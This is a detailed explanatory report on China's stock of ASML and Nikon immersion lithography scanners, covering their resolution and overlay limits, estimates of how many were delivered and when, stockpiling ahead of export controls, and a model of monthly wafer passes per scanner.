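# China's Immersion Lithography Scanners: How Many It Has, What They Can Produce and How Servicing Limits Affect Them

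## What is an immersion scanner, and why do China's most advanced chips depend on it?

An immersion scanner is a machine that prints chip patterns onto silicon wafers by shining ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Dutch company ASML accounts for about 90 percent of shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), and the Japanese firm Nikon makes most of the rest. Chip factories, or fabs, printed their smallest features with these machines until about 2019, when the first chips made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light went on sale. Leading fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States now use EUV for their smallest features. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so Chinese fabs still use immersion scanners for theirs. The number of advanced chips they can make depends heavily on how many scanners they have, how fast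 those scanners run and how reliably they work.

### How a scanner prints a pattern

A lithography machine is essentially a projector, according to ASML. It shines light through a mask (also called a reticle), a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. A column of lenses shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer, a 300 mm silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. The light changes the resist chemically, a developer washes part of it away, and the fab etches or implants the material underneath wherever the resist is gone. The fab then strips the remaining resist, lays down new material and starts the next layer. A chip takes 100 or more of these cycles, and cheaper, older machines handle the coarse layers.

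The lens exposes the wafer one rectangle, or field, at a time. Each field measures at most 26 by 33 mm, and the wafer moves between exposures. An older type of machine, the stepper, exposes the entire mask at once. *Photolithography Control System* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) describes how a scanner instead moves the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, in exact synchrony, while the light sweeps across them. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 full fields, and a scanner rated at 275 wafers per hour spends about 13 seconds on each wafer. One exposure of a whole wafer is called a pass, and passes can measure both a scanner's capacity and the number of exposures a chip design needs.

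Much of the difficulty lies in knowing where the wafer is. It enters the machine placed to within about 80 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair, according to *Aligning lithography to the nanometer* (van den Hurk, 2021). An optical sensor then reads alignment marks on the wafer and measures its position to a fraction of a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre). A second sensor maps the height of the surface, which can vary by as much as a thousand nanometres. To save time, modern scanners have two wafer stages that swap places, so one wafer can be measured while another is under the lens. Bart Paarhuis, an ASML engineer, said in a talk reported by Raaijmakers (2021) that it is quite easy to make a scanner faster by cutting the time it spends on measurement. Doing so makes it less accurate, so a figure for wafers per hour is hard to interpret unless the accuracy at that speed is also given.

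### The resolution limit

How small a feature can the machine print? ASML gives the standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, including the shape of the illumination, the design of the mask and the behaviour of the resist. It cannot go below 0.25. A row of fine lines on a mask splits the light into several beams, and the lens must catch at least two of them to reproduce the lines. When the incoming light is tilted as far as the optics allow, the finest row that still sends two beams through the lens corresponds to k1 = 0.25.

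Immersion scanners use light of 193 nm. Without water between lens and wafer the numerical aperture could not exceed 1; with it, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains, the best machines reach 1.35. So the theoretical limit is

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm.

Production falls slightly short of that. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists 38 nm for lines that all run in one direction and 40 nm under more general illumination. Those figures correspond to k1 of about 0.27 and 0.28, which leaves little room for improvement. Both are half-pitches, the width of one line in a pattern where lines and gaps are equally wide. The pitch, from the start of one line to the start of the next, is twice as much, or 76 nm at best.

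This limit has hardly moved in almost two decades. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) announced a machine with the same aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm, at 131 wafers per hour. Later models are much faster and more accurate, but none prints a finer line in one pass.

### Multipatterning and overlay

The limit matters because advanced chips need lines far closer together than 76 nm. Names such as "7nm-class" refer to a generation of transistor density, not to any actual dimension on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* lists the pitch of the tightest metal wires at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as 64 nm in its 16nm process, 40 nm at 7nm and 28 nm at 5nm, all too fine for a single immersion pass. Fabs get round the limit by multipatterning, building one fine layer from several passes, or from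 one pass plus deposited and etched spacers. In the simplest version, the fab prints every other line, etches it, and then prints the missing lines in between. In the spacer version, the scanner prints widely spaced lines, then the fab coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for every line printed. Doing this twice leaves four, a technique called self-aligned quadruple patterning.

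The formula shows how far each trick reaches. Halving the pitch once brings 40 nm within range, because the scanner then has to print only an 80 nm pitch, at a k1 of 0.28. It cannot produce 28 nm: the scanner would need to print a 56 nm pitch, and the k1 of 0.20 is below the floor. Quadrupling works, since the scanner starts from a comfortable 112 nm, and SemiAnalysis arrives at a k1 of 0.391 for that case. On resolution alone, then, nothing stops an immersion scanner from making 5nm-class wiring. (SemiAnalysis also writes that quadruple patterning requires four layers of lithography to be lined up. That is wrong for the spacer method, where deposition and etching do the multiplying.)

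Multipatterning instead demands accurate placement, or overlay, measured as the distance in nanometres between where one printed pattern lands on another and where it was meant to land. If a fab prints alternate lines in two passes and the second lands 3 nm to the right, every other gap is 3 nm too narrow and the rest are 3 nm too wide. Spacers avoid this error because the thickness of the film sets the gaps, but the fab still needs further passes to cut the long lines into useful lengths. At a 28 nm pitch, with lines and gaps of 14 nm, an ideal cut that strays by more than about 7 nm starts to damage the neighbouring line. Other errors, such as rough edges and uneven line widths, use up much of that margin. Even a misalignment too small to break a chip slows it and wastes power, Paarhuis pointed out, because it leaves less contact area between layers and so increases electrical resistance.

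A 7nm process must keep overlay error on the finished product within 3.5 nm, of which the scanner can contribute up to 2.5 nm, according to ASML figures in AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. For a 5nm process, the limit on the finished product falls to 2.4 nm.

Overlay also depends on whether the same scanner prints both patterns. Each scanner distorts the image in its own way, which Middleton (2023), in *Overachieving with overlay control*, calls a distortion fingerprint. When one scanner prints both patterns, much of the distortion is the same in each and cancels. When two scanners are used, the difference between their fingerprints becomes an error, so the relevant specification is matched-machine overlay, which is always larger than the single-machine figure. A fab can send wafers back to the same scanner for the most sensitive layers, but they may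 then have to wait while other scanners sit idle.

The scanner's lenses warm up as light passes through them, which shifts the pattern. The machine constantly measures such changes and corrects them by moving its lens elements and stages, so it holds its rated overlay only while its sensors, moving parts and calibration are in order.

### The ASML models that matter

Five ASML models, all with a numerical aperture of 1.35, come up often in discussions of China's chip industry. Letters after the number mark versions (1970Ci, 1980Di, 1980Fi), but regulators and journalists usually just write 1970i or 1980i.

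| Model | First shipped | Wafers per hour | Single-machine overlay | Matched-machine overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1970i | 2013 | over 250 | under 2 nm (probably this type) | up to 4.5 nm (sister model) |
| NXT:1980i | 2015 | 275; latest version 330 | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 275 | 1.4 nm | no figure found |
| NXT:2050i | by early 2021 | 295 | 1.0 nm | about 1.5 nm |
| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 295 | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm |

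ASML (2014) quoted overlay "below 2 nanometers" for the 1970i without saying whether that was on one machine or between machines. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* lists 2.5 nm on one machine and 4.5 nm between machines for a close sibling, so the quoted figure is almost certainly for a single machine, and the 1970i's between-machine overlay is probably somewhat better than the sibling's. When the 1980i launched, ASML (2015) claimed about 2 nm between machines, but the table uses the more cautious 2.5 nm from the current product page. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* also lists 2.5 nm, but that figure measures how well the scanner's patterns line up with an EUV machine's on real products. This is a harder test, so the figure does not belong in the same column. The 2050i entry is calculated from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*, which lists 1.3 nm for the newer model, 13 percent better than its predecessor.

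The fastest machine in this range is the latest version of the 2015 design, which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* rates at 330 wafers per hour and recommends for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive ones. The main advantage of the 2050i and 2100i is better overlay, the accuracy with which layers line up. The 1980i is only just accurate enough for a 7nm-class process, because its matched-machine overlay uses the scanner's entire 2.5 nm allowance. At 5nm the same figure exceeds the overlay budget for the entire product, so a fab with only 1980i machines would have to keep its critical layers on a single scanner or find large corrections elsewhere. Counts of China's scanners therefore need to distinguish between models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirms that all five models now need a Dutch export licence.

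### China without EUV

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of that in an immersion scanner. Standard EUV machines have a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but the formula still gives far finer lines, and these machines print 13 nm lines in a single pass. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to deny China the technology. Chinese customers had already placed orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The block has held since.

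Chinese fabs responded by using immersion scanners for multipatterning. The leader is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). SMIC was selling 7nm-class chips by 2022, and it makes processors for Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company that is also China's main designer of AI chips. Multipatterning is expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps without EUV, compared with nine with it. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as low as 20 percent.

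Like SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong has immersion scanners, and so do China's two big memory makers, CXMT, which makes the working memory (DRAM) that sits beside processors, and YMTC, which makes flash storage. The memory makers' machines matter because a scanner that prints memory could in principle print processors instead. The most recent count, reported in October in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026), is 343 immersion scanners in the country, 270 of which can make 7nm-class chips.

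A fleet of that kind limits output. The monthly ceiling is the number of passes the scanners can make in a month divided by the number each advanced wafer needs. To illustrate with round numbers, ten scanners making 100,000 passes a month each could produce at most 25,000 wafers a month if each wafer needed 40 passes. A finer process needs more passes per wafer, so the same machines turn out fewer wafers. Actual output can fall well below the ceiling if etching tools or skilled engineers run short, or if the fab uses its scanners for other work.

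The ceiling also falls as machines wear out. The American Enterprise Institute says scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's own staff often do the work on site. If each of the ten scanners in the example lost a tenth of its working hours, the ceiling would drop to 22,500 wafers. A scanner whose overlay has drifted may run as many hours as before but be too inaccurate to print the layers that need precise alignment.

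## How many immersion scanners has China bought, and when?

There is no public list of the scanners in Chinese fabs. ASML reports how many immersion scanners it ships worldwide each year and what share of its sales goes to China, but not how many of those scanners go there, so outsiders have to estimate. The fullest estimate comes from the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), which wants a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China. It counts 343 deliveries since 2012, about half of them in 2024 and 2025.

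### The CTS count

CTS made its analysis in September 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), and the technology press reported on it in early October. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives the numbers by model as of the start of 2026.

| Model | Delivered since 2012 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 | 79% |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 6% |
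| NXT:2000i | 6 | 2% |
| All others (the remainder) | 45 | 13% |

The 45 others are probably older ASML scanners, such as the 1970i and the 1965Ci. Their matched-machine overlay is too loose for the most sensitive layers of a 7nm-class chip, but they can still print the many less sensitive layers, which frees up better machines.

WinFuture gives a total of 296 machines for the three named models, but its figures for each model (270, 22 and 6) add up to 298. It doesn't explain the difference, and one of the four figures is probably an error. The gap is under 1 percent and does not affect anything that follows, but 298 is the better number to use because readers can check it.

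The number of scanners able to make 7nm-class chips should also be 298. Shilov reported 270, which counts only the 1980i, but the 2000i and 2050i are more accurate and can do the same work. For a 5nm-class process, the 1980i's matched-machine overlay is too loose, and only the 28 newer scanners, 8 percent of the total, have a better specification.

These figures are for deliveries, so they include any scanners that fabs have scrapped, stripped for parts or never unpacked. WinFuture notes that nobody can say how many of the better machines still work.

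### How to get from sales figures to machines

WinFuture reports CTS's results but not the method behind them. Its report gives two annual estimates, 90 machines of the 1980i type in 2024 and 89 in 2025, at a combined cost of more than €11.6 billion. These are a good clue to the method, because a short calculation from ASML's published accounts gives almost the same numbers.

China cannot buy EUV machines, so nearly everything it spends on new ASML systems goes on DUV scanners, both immersion machines and cheaper "dry" ones that work without water. Dividing China's spending by ASML's total DUV sales gives China's share of those sales. If China's share of immersion scanners is about the same, multiplying that share by the number of immersion scanners ASML shipped gives an estimate of how many went to China.

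ASML reported system sales of about €21.8 billion for 2024, of which 41 percent went to China. It reported DUV sales of about €12.8 billion and shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide.

0.41 × 21.8 ≈ €8.9 billion; 8.9 / 12.8 ≈ 70%; 70% of 129 ≈ 90 scanners.

In 2025, system sales were about €24.5 billion, China's share was 33 percent, and DUV sales were about €12.0 billion. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* gives the number of immersion scanners as 131.

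0.33 × 24.5 ≈ €8.1 billion; 8.1 / 12.0 ≈ 67%; 67% of 131 ≈ 88 scanners.

The American Enterprise Institute also takes 70 percent of 129 to reach its figure of about 90 for 2024. CTS may have used the same method or a different one, but if both organisations started from the same accounts, their agreement is weak evidence.

The cost figure isn't independent evidence either. CTS probably multiplied its count of 179 machines by an assumed price of €65 million, which gives €11.64 billion and matches the stated "more than €11.6 billion". That price is reasonable, since ASML's average for all immersion models in 2024 was around €75 million and the 1980i is one of the cheaper ones.

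(The press disagrees about what the 41 and 33 percent measure. WinFuture calls them shares of the systems ASML shipped, while HardverFokusz.hu calls them shares of revenue. They are shares of the value of system sales. The distinction matters because a dry scanner can cost a fifth as much as an immersion scanner or less, so a share of machines would give quite a different answer.)

The estimate of 90 a year relies on a weak assumption, that China's share of immersion scanners matches its share of all DUV machines. Chinese fabs make many older, larger chips, which mostly need dry scanners. If China's purchases leaned towards dry machines, it bought fewer than 90 immersion scanners a year.

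ASML's accounts can be used to estimate the minimum number of immersion scanners China bought in 2024 and 2025. China spent about €17.0 billion on ASML systems in those two years. ASML's worldwide sales of dry scanners, which make up roughly a quarter of its DUV sales, were about €6.2 billion over the same period, and its sales of measuring equipment were about €1.5 billion. Even if China had, unrealistically, bought all of both, it would still have spent €9.3 billion on immersion scanners, enough for about 140 at €65 million each. CTS's figure of 179 is above that minimum and could be too high by at most about 40 machines. A higher price per machine would lower the minimum somewhat.

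The manufacturers' own records provide better evidence. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, draws on sales data from the leading makers of chip equipment. It found that ASML sold a majority of its immersion DUV systems to China. That means more than half, but the share could be well above or below 70 percent.

### Why other totals differ

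Several other numbers circulate, from 180 to 1,400, and most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each one counts.

*Lithography War*, a late-November essay by @lithos_graphein (2026), gives the figure closest to CTS's, about 350 advanced scanners in operation. CTS's 343 counts deliveries, so the two figures agree only if almost no scanners have been retired or stored and a few more arrived during 2026. More likely, 350 is a rounded version of the same kind of estimate, and the essay uses "in operation" loosely.

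AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That figure makes sense as a count of immersion scanners, but it is far too low for all DUV machines, which include dry scanners. ASML ships several hundred DUV machines a year, and China accounted for around 70 percent of its DUV sales in 2024. The figure covers four years, while CTS's covers fourteen, and it excludes the 89 machines of 2025.

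The largest figure, almost 1,400, comes from Shen Bo, the president of ASML China, who spoke to the local press at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2023. TMTPost (2023) reported it as the number of ASML machines installed in the country. According to SemiWiki's fuller account, Shen was giving the expected total at the end of that year for "photolithography machines plus measurement machines". On CTS's figures, China had received about 164 immersion scanners by then, or some 12 percent of the 1,400. The rest were dry scanners and measuring equipment. The 1,400 figure is therefore compatible with 343, but using it as the number of machines that could print advanced chips at that date overstates the number by a factor of about eight.

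Reports in 2023 that ASML planned to install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 were wrong. ASML told Tom's Hardware that this was a mistranslation, and that 600 was its target for yearly worldwide production by 2025 or 2026 (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*, 2023). TechPowerUp later repeated the error, describing the 600 as a plan for China that export restrictions had thwarted.

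### Purchases by year

CTS's totals and the AI Futures Project's four-year figure give a rough history. CTS counts 343 machines, 179 of them from 2024 and 2025, which leaves 164 from earlier years. If the AI Futures Project's figure of 180 for 2021 to 2024 is right, and 90 of those arrived in 2024, then about 90 arrived from 2021 to 2023 and about 74 from 2012 to 2020.

The share-of-sales method gives a somewhat different split, with about 65 immersion scanners for 2023 and about 25 each for 2021 and 2022. That makes about 115 over the three years, which would leave only about 50 for 2012 to 2020. The table shows the two methods' estimates as ranges.

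| Period | Immersion scanners delivered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | 50–74 | 6–8 |
| 2021–2023 | 90–115 | 30–38 |
| 2024 | 90 | 90 |
| 2025 | 89 | 89 |
| Total | 343 | 25 |

The entries for 2024 and 2025 cover only the 1980i. If other models arrived in those years, a few machines would move to lower rows of the table, but the total would not change.

China therefore received immersion scanners in 2024 and 2025 at more than twice the average rate of the previous three years, and more than ten times the rate of the 2010s. In both years it took about two-thirds of the immersion scanners ASML made.

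### Buying ahead of the controls

The rise started in the middle of 2023. China bought less than a tenth of ASML's systems by value in the first quarter of that year and 46 percent in the third. SemiWiki reported the third-quarter figure, along with signs that Chinese fabs were buying more than they needed in the near term. Over the full year, China accounted for 26.3 percent of ASML's total sales, including service, according to TechPowerUp.

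The timing of the purchases closely fits the export rules. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for the 2000i and more advanced models in September 2023. A US rule of 17 October 2023 then restricted what ASML calls "mid-critical" immersion machines, such as the 1980i, but only for a limited number of advanced fabs, as ASML explained in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*. The machines are so expensive that the surge showed up in national trade statistics. In Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed it to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

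ASML gave a different explanation. It said in 2023 that for years it had filled fewer than half of its Chinese customers' orders, and that when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, it used the free capacity to work through the backlog. Both explanations can be true. A machine that arrived in late 2023 may well have been on order since 2021 or 2022, when Chinese fabs already had good reason to expect tighter controls, so delivery dates don't show why the buyers ordered.

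The second wave of purchases came before September 2024, when the Dutch extended their licence requirement to the 1970i and 1980i. China spent a record $26 billion on chipmaking equipment of all kinds in the first seven months of that year, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024). ASML's quarterly results show that China's share of its system sales was nearly half in each of the first three quarters and fell to 27 percent in the fourth.

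China has only 28 of the more advanced immersion scanners, the 2000i and 2050i types, and most of them must have arrived before the Dutch rule of 2023 began to restrict sales. The number has presumably stayed about the same since.

A rush to beat the licence requirement explains only part of China's 1980i purchases. If China's immersion purchases in 2024 followed its overall spending with ASML, about 70 of that year's 90 machines arrived by the end of September and about 20 afterwards. Adding the 91 that came before 2024 gives roughly 160 machines bought before or around the time of the requirement. About 110 came later, some 40 percent of all the 1980i scanners in the country. Even if all the 2024 machines had arrived before the rule, the 89 from 2025 would still make up a third of the total.

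The rule slowed these sales for about a quarter but did not stop them, because the Dutch government could still approve individual exports, and did. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told a US House committee in November 2025 that the Netherlands still allowed certain Chinese firms to buy the 1980i for legacy chips, meaning older, larger types. CTS's main complaint is that a fab can buy a scanner for 28nm chips and later use the same scanner to print 7nm-class ones.

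Purchases have since slowed. China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

### The buyers

Nobody has published a breakdown of the 343 scanners by owner, so the number that SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC each have can only be guessed. This is a serious gap because a scanner at SMIC can switch to making AI processors much sooner than one in a memory production line.

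The committee's sales data show that state-owned enterprises supplied most of the equipment makers' Chinese revenue in 2024. The share of each manufacturer's worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned firms more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. These figures cover all kinds of chip equipment, including etching and deposition tools, so they don't directly show who bought the immersion scanners. They are consistent with the Chinese government having funded much of the buying rush.

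The restrictions also had gaps. US rules barred sales of advanced equipment to named companies and sites, but the House Select Committee on the CCP describes "substitute entities" that could still buy what the restricted firms could not. The US did not restrict those substitutes until later, perhaps December 2024. The committee also says Chinese firms were "aggressively acquiring" DUV equipment that the rules kept from particular companies but allowed into the rest of the country. Partial figures up to March and April 2025 show that the non-American manufacturers, which include ASML, sold only slightly less to restricted firms than in 2024.

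According to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China's 7nm-class chips were made on ASML machines that Chinese fabs had stockpiled before the restrictions. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC has been expanding its Beijing plants for 7nm and 14nm chips, and some of the later purchases may have gone to those lines.

Foreign chipmakers also run immersion scanners in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make memory chips in Xi'an and Wuxi, and TSMC has a fab in Nanjing. Together they probably have several dozen of the machines. ASML reports its China figures by where it ships machines, whoever owns the fab, so any estimate based on those figures includes the foreign plants' purchases. WinFuture describes the 343 both as machines delivered to China and as machines that Chinese chipmakers have. If the figure covers all deliveries to China,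 the number under Chinese control could be well below 343. The foreign-owned scanners are in China, but SMIC could not simply start using them.

### Machines in storage

Each scanner needs space in a clean room, a foundation that keeps out vibration, months of installation and calibration, and enough etching and deposition tools around it to handle the wafers it prints. CTS estimates that China bought 90 scanners in a year, so some of the recent purchases must have waited to be installed, and some may still be waiting. Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) reports that up to 90 ASML machines a year went into warehouses. Since 90 is CTS's estimate of all purchases, that could be true only if Chinese fabs installed no new scanners.

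Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that China's stockpile should last for several years of expansion. A rough calculation from the purchase figures suggests this is plausible. Chinese fabs bought 30 to 38 immersion scanners a year from 2021 to 2023. If that was as many as they could use, they needed 60 to 76 in 2024 and 2025 combined, but they bought 179. The surplus of 103 to 119 would last about three to four years at the same pace.

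This estimate probably overstates the reserve. ASML was leaving many Chinese orders unfilled, so the fabs might have used more machines if they could have got them, and they have been building new lines much faster since. At 60 machines a year, the surplus would be about 60 scanners and would last one more year. However, the surge of late 2023 was partly stockpiling, which would make the true need in those years lower and the reserve larger.

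A delivered scanner may never print anything, as an older case shows. According to SemiWiki, Hongxin Semiconductor, a start-up in Wuhan, used an ASML lithography system to help win more than $2 billion in funding from the provincial government. Two weeks later the company pledged the machine as security for an $80 million bank loan. Hongxin collapsed at the end of 2020 without making a wafer.

A scanner in storage adds nothing to output this month but can add a lot next year. Stored scanners would also delay the effect of future controls, because a fab could keep growing for a while after sales stop by installing them, though it might need ASML's engineers to install and run them.

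### What the counts miss

Three things do not show up in ASML's sales figures at all.

The largest gap in the count is probably Nikon, whose immersion scanners can also print advanced layers, as SemiAnalysis points out. CTS's breakdown names no Nikon model, but a supply chain executive told Nikkei that most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines, even if the models are old. If Nikon's share of China's purchases were the same as its share of the world market, at most a tenth, China would have up to 38 Nikon immersion scanners on top of the 343. This is a guess, because Nikon's share could easily be lower or higher in China than elsewhere. Some Nikon scanners could also be among the 45 machines without a named model.

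Second-hand machines are harder to estimate because ASML's new-system sales to China don't include scanners that Chinese fabs buy from chipmakers in Taiwan, Korea or Japan. The supply is likely to be small, since fabs tend to keep immersion scanners as long as they are useful, but no good estimate exists.

Retirements would lower the count. The oldest machines in it are about 14 years old, and ASML has long said that the great majority of systems it has sold are still running. If a tenth of the machines delivered before 2021 have been retired, China has lost only five to seven. Fabs may also have stripped a few scanners for parts to repair others, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

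Allowing for these gaps, between about 300 and 380 immersion scanners were physically in China at the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 343. The low figure uses the floor for 2024 and 2025, which removes about 40 machines, and subtracts a few more for retirements. The high figure adds the 38 possible Nikon machines. The range does not account for foreign-owned fabs, which could reduce the number under Chinese control by several dozen, or for machines still in their crates. Chinese-made immersion scanners do not affect the range because they went into production only in 2026.

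## How many wafer passes can one scanner make in a month?

In a busy fab, a 1980i, the type that makes up most of China's fleet, probably makes about 120,000 passes a month, roughly 60 percent of what it would make running nonstop at its rated speed.

The American Enterprise Institute gives each machine a "theoretical ceiling" of 2.4 million passes a year, which comes from running a 1980i at its original 275 wafers per hour without a pause:

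275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million a year, or about 200,000 a month.

The latest version, the 1980Fi, runs at 330 wafers per hour, which by the same calculation gives 2.9 million a year, or 241,000 a month. The institute thinks most of the machines China bought in 2024 were of the 1980Fi class, so 2.4 million a year is slightly low as a ceiling for them. A fab will get far fewer than 2.4 million a year out of either version.

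### Conditions behind the rated speed

Manufacturers quote a scanner's speed for a standard job. Nikon (2023) rates a comparable immersion scanner, the NSR-S636E, at 280 or more wafers per hour for a job that includes exposing 96 fields on each wafer. (A wafer has the area of only 82 full fields, but the scanner also exposes partial fields around the edge.) ASML's current product pages give a speed but no field count.

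A scanner processes fewer wafers per hour when each wafer has more fields. ASML (2011) offered an upgrade that took an earlier immersion scanner, the NXT:1950i, to 230 wafers per hour at 96 fields but only 200 at 125, so 30 percent more fields reduced the speed by 13 percent. ASML had announced the 1950i at more than 200 wafers per hour, yet its 2011 release gives the speed before the upgrade as 175. If the 175 refers to 125 fields, the equivalent at 96 fields is 175 × 230 / 200 ≈ 201, which would reconcile the two figures.

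The size of the chip determines how many fields a fab needs per wafer. For example, only one 26 by 25 mm processor fits in a field of 26 by 33 mm, so the fab shrinks the field to match and needs about a third more fields, roughly the 125-field case. Small chips waste less space because several fit in one field.

The standard job also has a fixed dose, the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist, usually 30 millijoules. A scanner's laser has limited power, so when a layer needs more light than the laser can deliver at full speed, the wafer has to move more slowly under the lens. ASML does not publish how much this slows the 1980i, but a rough estimate is possible. At 275 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 13.1 seconds. If half of that time is spent exposing the fields, and a layer needs a fifth more light than the laser can deliver at full speed, each wafer takes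 another 1.3 seconds and the rate falls to 250 wafers per hour.

### Hours when the scanner is not printing

The rated speed also leaves out all interruptions. Some, such as breakdowns, repairs and calibration, reduce availability. According to Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, the standard from SEMI, the chip-equipment trade association, defines availability as the probability that a machine can do its job when the fab needs it.

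ASML claims a worldwide uptime above 97 percent for the 1980Di, which means less than about 22 hours of downtime in a 730-hour month. But ASML schedules routine maintenance for times when the machine would be idle anyway, and under SEMI's definition that work need not count as downtime. A fab that wants to print around the clock has little idle time for maintenance, so its availability is probably a few percentage points lower. These figures also come from machines with ASML's support, and a scanner that lost that support would be out of action more often.

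A working scanner still has to wait for wafers and masks. It also depends on the track, the machine beside it that coats each wafer with resist and develops it afterwards. If the track stalls, the scanner stops too. Fabs leave some slack because queues grow very long as a machine approaches full use.

It is hard to establish how much time scanners spend waiting. SemiAnalysis estimates that fabs' long-term utilisation is around 80 percent. That figure compares a fab's output with its capacity and includes slumps in demand, so it is only a loose guide to an individual scanner. A Chinese line making scarce AI processors should have no shortage of orders, so 85 percent is a reasonable guess for its scanners' utilisation.

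### Losses while it is printing

Fabs move wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25, and a scanner loses some time at the start of each one. *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary*, which HGP Auction published for the sale of an older dry scanner, lists a limit of 13 seconds for exchanging the mask and another 13 seconds of overhead per lot. Newer machines may be quicker. At 275 wafers per hour, a lot of 25 takes 327 seconds, so an extra 26 seconds cuts the rate to about 255. With lots of five wafers, the rate would fall below 200.

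The loss is smaller when several lots in a row use the same mask. How often this happens depends on how many different chips a fab makes. *DUV 產品和商業機會* (Boom, 2024), an investor presentation by the head of ASML's DUV business, contrasted a customer with 1,500 products and one with 40. The larger number is typical of fabs making older chips. A line that prints a few AI processors in volume would have a smaller loss.

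Measuring alignment marks also takes time. According to Raaijmakers, the 2000i could measure 28 marks at 275 wafers per hour, but ASML found that raising the speed to 295 with the same measuring method left time for only 20. The eight extra marks therefore took 0.9 seconds per wafer, or about 0.11 seconds each. ASML then made the measurement faster, and the 2050i measures 55 marks at 295 wafers per hour. If measurement limited throughput, measuring 55 marks on a 2000i would add three seconds per wafer and lower the rate to about 224 wafers per hour.

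Some passes don't add to a fab's output. A fab often prints one or two wafers first, measures them and corrects the settings before it prints the rest of the lot. If a printed pattern is misplaced or the wrong width, the fab can usually strip the resist and print the layer again, which is called rework. Each test wafer or reprint uses a full pass. Chinese fabs don't publish the share of passes used for tests and rework, so the middle case below assumes 5 percent.

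### How multipatterning adds to the losses

de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, explain that ASML raised the speed from 250 to 275 wafers per hour because multipatterning was increasing the number of exposures. A fab that multipatterns also gets fewer useful passes out of each hour.

Waiting time grows the most, because more lots have to queue for one particular scanner to keep overlay tight. The 1980i's single-machine overlay figure applies only when each wafer returns to the same one of the scanner's two stages, which restricts scheduling further.

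Sending lots back to particular scanners also leads to more mask changes, because each machine handles a wider variety of layers and fewer consecutive lots share a mask. Rework rises because a placement error that would be acceptable on a coarse layer is too large on a split one. A fab may also measure more alignment marks, which slows the scanner. The number of fields per wafer doesn't change, because multipatterning uses the same field size for each pass.

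### The formula and three cases

The losses combine into one line:

passes per month = hourly rate × hours × availability × utilisation × rate efficiency

The hourly rate is the scanner's rated speed, and an average month has 730 hours. Availability is the share of those hours in which the scanner is able to work. Utilisation is the share of the available hours in which it is processing wafers. Rate efficiency is the number of useful passes per processing hour divided by the rated speed, and it covers mask changes, extra fields, higher doses, slower measurement, test wafers and rework. This breakdown is close to SEMI's standard for equipment productivity, which, as Applied Materials explains, sorts losses into availability, operational, rate and quality losses. Rate efficiency here includes both rate and quality losses.

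| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated wafers per hour | 330 | 275 | 275 |
| Hours per month | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| Availability | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Utilisation | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| Rate efficiency | 90% | 74% | 59% |
| **Passes per month** | **200,000** | **120,000** | **80,000** |
| Passes per day | 6,600 | 3,900 | 2,600 |

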